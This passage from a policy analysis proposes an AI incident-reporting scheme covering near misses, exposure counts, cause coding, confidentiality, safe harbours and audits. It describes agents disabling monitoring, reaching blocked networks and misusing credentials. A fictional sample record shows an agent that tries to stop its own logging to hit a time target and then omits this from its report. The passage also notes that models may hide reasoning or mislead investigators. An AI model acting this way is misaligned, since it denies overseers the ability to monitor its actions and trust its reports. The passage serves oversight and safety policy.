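| Serious event | Someone suffers serious harm or is in imminent danger; or, even without known harm, someone takes a model's weights, a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, or the developer loses control of a model | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Deadlines from New York's law; triggers without harm are a published proposal |
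| Near-miss record | An agent reaches a network that its test was supposed to block, acts outside its task, tries to disable or alter monitoring, or uses login details that nobody gave it | Every quarter, with a separate record for each event | Published proposal to include near misses; the triggers and timing are inferences |
| Exposure count | The quarter ends, even if nothing happened | Every quarter | Existing practice in insurance, inference for AI |

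The triggers that don't depend on harm come from Gomez and colleagues. They borrowed the idea from the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report any case of smallpox without waiting for an epidemic. Their main argument is that a developer may see the dangerous event but never its result. If someone steals a model's weights in March and uses them to hurt people in December, a law that requires a report only after an injury delays the report by nine months.

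Gomez and colleagues tested their full set of eight criteria on ten incidents to see which would qualify for an international response. Five were escalated, two received a lower-level alert and three were discarded. The criteria worked well for a severe event with a clear start, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for small harms that add up. For example, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. That case qualified as severe only because the criteria allow incidents with a common cause to be counted together.

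This is a small test, and the people who designed the criteria also judged the results. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. But grouping incidents is well established, since EU rules already require financial companies to combine computer failures that have the same root cause. An AI plan could similarly require prompt notice when, say, five near misses in a quarter appear to have one cause.

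Some harms, such as a chatbot slowly worsening some users' delusions, have no start date and no single event to report. For these, Gomez and colleagues propose measuring the rate of harm continuously and filing a report when it rises abnormally. This would first require a reliable baseline, which they admit will take sustained data collection and probably data from several developers.

A report of no incidents is almost useless without the quarterly exposure count, which lets readers estimate how high the incident rate could be. Suppose a developer's monitors check 2 million runs and would catch every case of a certain failure, but find none. If the true rate were 1.5 per million, the expected number of cases would be 3, and the chance of seeing none would be e^(−3), or about 5%. The rate is therefore probably below 1.5 per million.

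Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, objected in Bloomberg Government's article that sweeping requirements would burden companies and might produce little useful information. He preferred to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. Car safety regulators couldn't read everything they received, which supports him to some extent. This is a good reason to keep the list of fast notices short, but a weaker reason to leave out near misses if software produces the records and the collecting body has enough staff to analyse them.

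### Classifying behaviour and causes

Several classification schemes already exist, and they record quite different things. Suppose someone asks an agent to free some disk space and it deletes a customer's files:

| Scheme | What it classifies | How it would record the deletion | Weakness for finding misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's AI Harm Framework | Harm, actual or potential | A tangible loss that has occurred | The harm would be the same if a hacker had directed the agent |
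| Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) | The system's purpose, its technology and the technical failure | Computer maintenance; language model; a failure marked "known" or "potential" | Categories based on technology go out of date |
| MIT's causal taxonomy | Who or what caused the event, whether it was intentional, and when | The AI, after deployment, with uncertain intent | Coders have to judge intent |
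| OECD's common reporting framework | 29 criteria, including harm, context and causes | The agent as direct cause or contributing factor, with details of its autonomy | It asks for a lot of causal detail at the start |
| Template by Sidhu and colleagues | Observed behaviour, systems, impact and suspected causes | "Deleted 3,000 files", with possible causes in another field | It requires details of an impact, which a near miss may not have |

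Sidhu and colleagues argue that one database can use several of these schemes, because they are useful for answering different questions. The AI Incident Database hosts several, but nobody has applied any of them to all of its incidents.

Their own template is the best starting point for a plan, because reporters can begin with what they know, add the rest in follow-up reports, and mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. A plan would have to make the impact fields optional for near misses and add fields for exposure, safeguards and whether the agent could have completed its task.

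In slides on AI incident response, NIST proposed a simpler division between attacks on AI systems and incidents that AI induces. The second group covers both misuse and malfunction, so it would include both a criminal using a chatbot to write scam emails and an agent ignoring its limits. A pool for misalignment would have to separate the two.

#### How far coders agree

A classification is useful only if different people apply it in much the same way. Sidhu and colleagues say reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, but neither they nor Gomez and colleagues report how often this happens. In the older AI Incident Database exercise, 44 of 100 cases were unclear, which is not encouraging.

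Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two people sort 100 reports by main cause, and each blames the model in 20 reports and the way someone set it up in the other 80. They agree on 76. If they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. *Cohen's kappa*, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is

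(0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Both people blamed the model in only eight reports, although at least one of them did so in 32. Anyone looking for misalignment would care most about those 32 reports, so the apparently respectable 76% would conceal a serious problem.

The collecting body could have two people independently code a sample of reports every quarter, calculate kappa for each field, and rewrite the instructions for any field where it is low. This is an inference, but researchers could easily test it now with published accounts of the 2026 incidents.

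#### Behaviour before motive

The form should have a field for what the agent did, followed by a separate one for why. Sidhu and colleagues tell reporters to describe observable behaviour in the first field and avoid causal explanations there. Ezell and colleagues similarly define "cognitive errors" as observable flaws in an agent's output or behaviour, without assuming a human-like state of mind.

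Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because people can rarely determine it when they first assess an incident. Anthropic's change of mind about the motive for its break-ins supports that choice. If the first reports had required a motive, the pool would have contained the wrong one for more than a month.

An agent's written reasoning is evidence about its motive but doesn't settle it. As Ezell and colleagues point out, the reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its answer, and training that penalises suspicious reasoning can teach a model to hide it. Matias and Zhang go further and argue that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that there is no reliable way to minimise the problem. The form should therefore have a separate, dated field for explanations, where investigators can add a new explanation without deleting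 earlier ones.

#### A code for what doesn't fit

Any list of causes will become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a scheme based on the technology in use before transformers, the design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other" in such a scheme.

An "unclassified" code keeps such cases from being lost in the wrong category, but only if someone reads them. A panel could review all unclassified records every quarter and create a new code when, for example, records from two companies describe the same behaviour. It would then recode the old records, much as insurers applied the COVID-19 codes to earlier claims. Each record should also state which edition of the code list the reporter used, so that readers don't mistake a new code for a new danger.

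### Measuring exposure

Car insurers can count car-years, but AI agents have several possible units, and the choice can reverse a comparison. Take two developers with ten near misses each:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Average length of a run | 3 minutes | 5 hours |
| Agent hours | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Near misses per million runs | 10 | 100 |
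| Near misses per 100,000 agent hours | 20 | 2 |

B's rate is ten times higher per run but ten times lower per hour. Both figures are correct. B's higher rate per run is unsurprising, because more can go wrong in a five-hour run than in a three-minute one.

Agent hours handle long tasks better, but they depend on hardware speed. If new chips make an agent twice as fast, it does the same work in half the hours, so its incident rate per hour doubles although it behaves as before. Tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, don't depend on speed. However, models divide text into tokens differently, and a wordy model would look safer because it produces more of them.

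One large advantage of tokens is that auditors could compare reported totals with invoices, since developers bill many customers by the token. Testing and internal use produce no invoices, but developers should still have records of the computing power those runs used.

The plan should probably collect the number of runs and agent hours, and use token counts as a check. Companies would report each measure separately for training, testing, internal use and public use, and for agents with and without internet access. Combining these categories would mix very different risks, as Anthropic's two break-in rates showed.

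The fourth measure is the share of activity that the developer monitors and how well the monitors work. Suppose a developer makes 10 million runs, monitors 40% of them and finds six cases of unauthorised access. Its monitors catch 75% of the fake cases that staff plant as a test. The 4 million monitored runs would then contain about 6 / 0.75 = 8 cases, or two per million. Dividing six by all 10 million runs would give only 0.6 per million. The higher estimate assumes that the monitored runs are typical and that real cases are as easy to catch as planted ones. The second assumption is doubtful if an agent hides what it does.

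Developers already publish figures that show why a common unit matters. As Gomez and colleagues describe, OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than one in 1,000 interactions with Claude. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the companies measured different problems and OpenAI counted users while Anthropic counted interactions. If users averaged ten conversations a week and each affected user showed risk factors in only one, 0.07% of users would correspond to 0.007% of conversations.

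### A sample record

Here is how a fictional developer, Larkfield, might report a near miss that occurred in its own offices. Most of the fields come from the published templates. The fields on safeguards, on whether the task was possible and on who gave instructions reflect the 2026 incidents and the federal definition of a control incident. The last column shows the widest audience for each entry.

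| Field | Entry | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Record | 27-0418, initial report, code list edition 1 | Collecting body |
| Reporter | Larkfield, developer | Collecting body |
| Dates | Happened 9 February 2027 (known); detected 11 February (known) | Collecting body; other members see the quarter |
| Trigger | Agent tried to disable monitoring | Public, in combined counts |
| Outcome | Near miss: a permission check blocked the command | Public, in combined counts |
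| Observed behaviour | The agent's task was to cut a software test from 20 minutes to 5. It sent a command to stop the service that logs its actions. When this failed, it tried twice more from another account. It then cut the test to 11 minutes by other means. Its final message did not mention the attempts. | Members, in a rewritten form |
| Model | Heron 4.1, unreleased | Collecting body |
| Setting | Internal use, software engineering | Members |
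| Tools | Command line and code editor, no internet access | Members |
| Safeguards | Permission check on, daily log review on, live monitor off | Members |
| Could the agent complete the task as set? | No (estimated): logging alone took 6 minutes | Members |
| Did anyone direct the action? | No: reviewers found no such instruction in the agent's inputs (known) | Members |
| Suspected causes | Conflict between the time target and logging; possibly training that rewarded speed (estimated) | Members |
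| Cause code | Unclassified | Members |
| Count | One event, one run, three attempts | Members |
| Evidence | Full logs and written reasoning, which Larkfield will keep until February 2029 | Collecting body, on request |
| Fix | Larkfield removed the second account's access on 15 February | Members |

The record includes the fact that the agent's final message left out the attempts, which would matter if other agents did the same, but it doesn't include a judgment that the agent was deceptive. If investigators later found a hidden instruction in the agent's inputs, Larkfield would send a follow-up report and the collecting body would reclassify the event as an attack.

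Larkfield would report its exposure separately. Suppose its internal coding agents made 2.4 million runs that quarter, and the log review covered 70% of them and caught 80% of planted cases. That is equivalent to monitoring about 1.3 million runs perfectly. One case is too few for a useful rate, but the panel reviewing unclassified records might find two more from another developer in which agents also attacked their logs when given an impossible time limit. The panel could then create a cause code for conflicts between a task and its oversight, and alert the other members so they can search for more cases.

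That search would be possible only if the logs still existed. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. They recommend a similar default period, with extensions for investigations and riskier uses. But 30 days seems too short for agents with access to real systems, since Anthropic took seven months to find one break-in among the 2026 incidents. Some customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, so they would need to keep the logs themselves.

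### Who could see the reports

The last column of the sample record lists three levels of access. The collecting body sees everything, members see de-identified descriptions, and the public sees combined figures. Croxton and colleagues propose a similar arrangement that lets a company reveal its identity only to the hub's staff. Companies that share a redacted version of their incident with other contributors could see more of the pool's data, an arrangement much like the banks' give-to-get rule.

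De-identification would work poorly at first. If the members were the six companies in the White House accord described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each member reading a record would have five suspects. If the record involved a browser agent and only two of the five had one, only those two would remain. The number of runs would give another clue, since a company with 60% of all runs would be the obvious first guess.

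The collecting body could better hide the source of a report by rewriting descriptions and leaving out product details. It could also delay a warning until a second company reported the same failure, but if the failure was dangerous, it would be better to warn members promptly and accept that some will guess the source. Including hosts and deployers would help disguise the source of failures in public use, but not of failures in the testing of unreleased models.

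Publishing figures raises a similar difficulty. The collecting body would normally publish a number only if it combined data from at least three companies. With six members, reports of the rarest behaviours would often come from only one or two, so this rule would withhold figures on the behaviours the public has most reason to know about. In those cases, the body could publish a short description of the behaviour without saying how often it happened.

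### Safe harbours and negligence

Confidentiality doesn't prevent a court from ordering a company to hand over its report. GovAI therefore recommends piloting safe harbours, and *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting system. The federal government may be moving in this direction. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the software company Emergent's news page, says the White House's AI task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Such a policy would affect only agencies' actions, not private lawsuits.

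New York's law doesn't let private parties sue over violations, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains. They may still be able to sue on other grounds, such as negligence, and a candid report would help their case.

The main objection is that a safe harbour could protect companies that deserve to lose in court. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for frontier AI rules. Suppose Larkfield reports in February that its agents tamper with their logs, does nothing about it, and in August an agent disables the logs at a hospital and corrupts patients' records. The February report would be the best evidence that Larkfield knew of the danger, and a law that kept it out of court would protect Larkfield's negligence.

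Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society argues the opposite in Bloomberg Government's article. She thinks a well-designed reporting system reduces the risk of litigation, because a company that took part and acted on what it learned can show that it behaved reasonably. She is right about companies that fix the problem, but those that don't would not have this defense, nor should they.

A narrow safe harbour could answer most of the objection. As with hospitals, the law would protect the report and the analysis but not the original logs. It would also let the collecting body tell a court when a company first reported a type of failure and whether it completed the fix it promised. The hospital's lawyers could then show that Larkfield had known since February, without seeing its engineers' candid discussion of the causes. A company that filed late or left out important facts would lose the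 protection. These conditions are inferences, and lawyers would argue about what counts as the same type of failure.

Near misses are best suited to a pilot because nobody has been hurt, so no victim loses a claim at the time. The pilot could protect near-miss reports for two years at some companies and not others, or start the protection at different times at different companies. If protected companies reported no larger a share of the near misses auditors found in their logs than unprotected companies did, lawmakers would have a good reason to end the protection.

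### Government, industry or an independent body

Wei and Heim found that regulators usually run mandatory reporting systems, while bodies without regulatory power usually run systems for learning and may win more trust. Croxton and colleagues chose NIST to host a voluntary hub for that reason, and estimated that it would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. According to Hoefer, the federal guidance of October 2026 already gives companies channels for sharing incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. The White House task force also put Emil Michael, a senior Department of War official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents.

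A federal agency's independence can change quickly, however. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer that competes for government contracts, or is in a dispute with the administration, might hesitate to report its worst failures to an agency under that kind of pressure.

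The industry could collect the reports itself through the Frontier Model Forum, whose staff know the technology and whose members have already agreed to share information. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stronger AI safety measures, found that the details of how companies implement and use that agreement were unclear. The members would also choose the definitions by which others judge them. Matias and Zhang ask for strong standards to document and minimise conflicts of interest, and those standards would be hard to meet if developers controlled the board.

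The insurers' arrangement is the most promising model. A regulator would designate an independent collecting body, approve its plan and have the right to inspect it, but the body would have no power to punish anyone. Developers could have seats on its board but not a majority. Serious events would go directly to the regulator, which needs to act on them, while near misses and exposure counts would go to the collecting body. This division of reports is inferred from insurance and aviation, and it would cost more than a single office.

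Investigations need a third kind of organisation. GovAI and CSET both call for independent investigations. Wei and Heim point to the National Transportation Safety Board, which companies have been more willing to cooperate with because it has no regulatory power and lets outside experts take part. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes going further by giving a government agency some access to a model's internals and the power to make all relevant AI providers strengthen their security. That power suits a regulator better than an investigator that depends on cooperation.

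### Audits and penalties

AI companies have no public accounts of their failures, so auditors would need another way to find missing reports. They could draw a random sample of a developer's monitoring alerts and check which met a trigger. If 40 did and the company had reported 34 of them, auditors would estimate that its reporting was 85% complete, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 93%. They could also plant test cases to measure how often the monitors catch them, and check exposure counts against invoices and computing records.

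The Institute for Security and Technology argues that while there are only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments of frontier models could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The argument applies at least as well to audits of incident reports, because a private auditor with five possible clients would find it hard to risk upsetting one.

Penalties should be small for honest mistakes and large for concealment, as they are in insurance. Fining companies for every incident would encourage them to stop looking for incidents, whereas fining them for each reportable event that they left out and an auditor found would encourage them to look for incidents and report them.

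### A substitute for the insurer's licence

Insurers report because they need a licence to sell insurance. AI developers need no equivalent licence, and they decide how, when and what to report after an AI breakout (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). The White House task force has warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Such pressure can work for a while, but it depends on who is in office and doesn't specify what a company must put in a quarterly report.

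New York's registration system is the closest thing to a licence. But the daily fine for operating there without a current disclosure statement adds up to only $365,000 a year, which the largest companies would hardly notice. If the state made up-to-date incident and exposure reports a condition of registration, and raised the fine to a share of revenue, its power over AI companies would be much closer to the power states have over insurers. Both changes would probably need new legislation.

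IAPS suggests a bond that a developer would pay before joining and get back in stages if it took part in good faith. If the bond were $100 million and the developer recovered $10 million a year, it would have only $20 million at stake after eight years, even though its models might be far more dangerous by then. A permanent deposit that the developer topped up as its exposure grew would avoid this. But a bond alone can't make developers join, and those that expected to hide their failures would have the most reason to stay out.

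Governments could also refuse to buy AI from companies that don't report. This would need no licence and could start with the next contract. It might persuade the largest American developers, but it would have little effect on foreign developers or companies that host open models if they sell nothing to the government. A legal duty would still be the most reliable way to get companies to report, and the safe harbour and access to other companies' records would give them reasons to report well.
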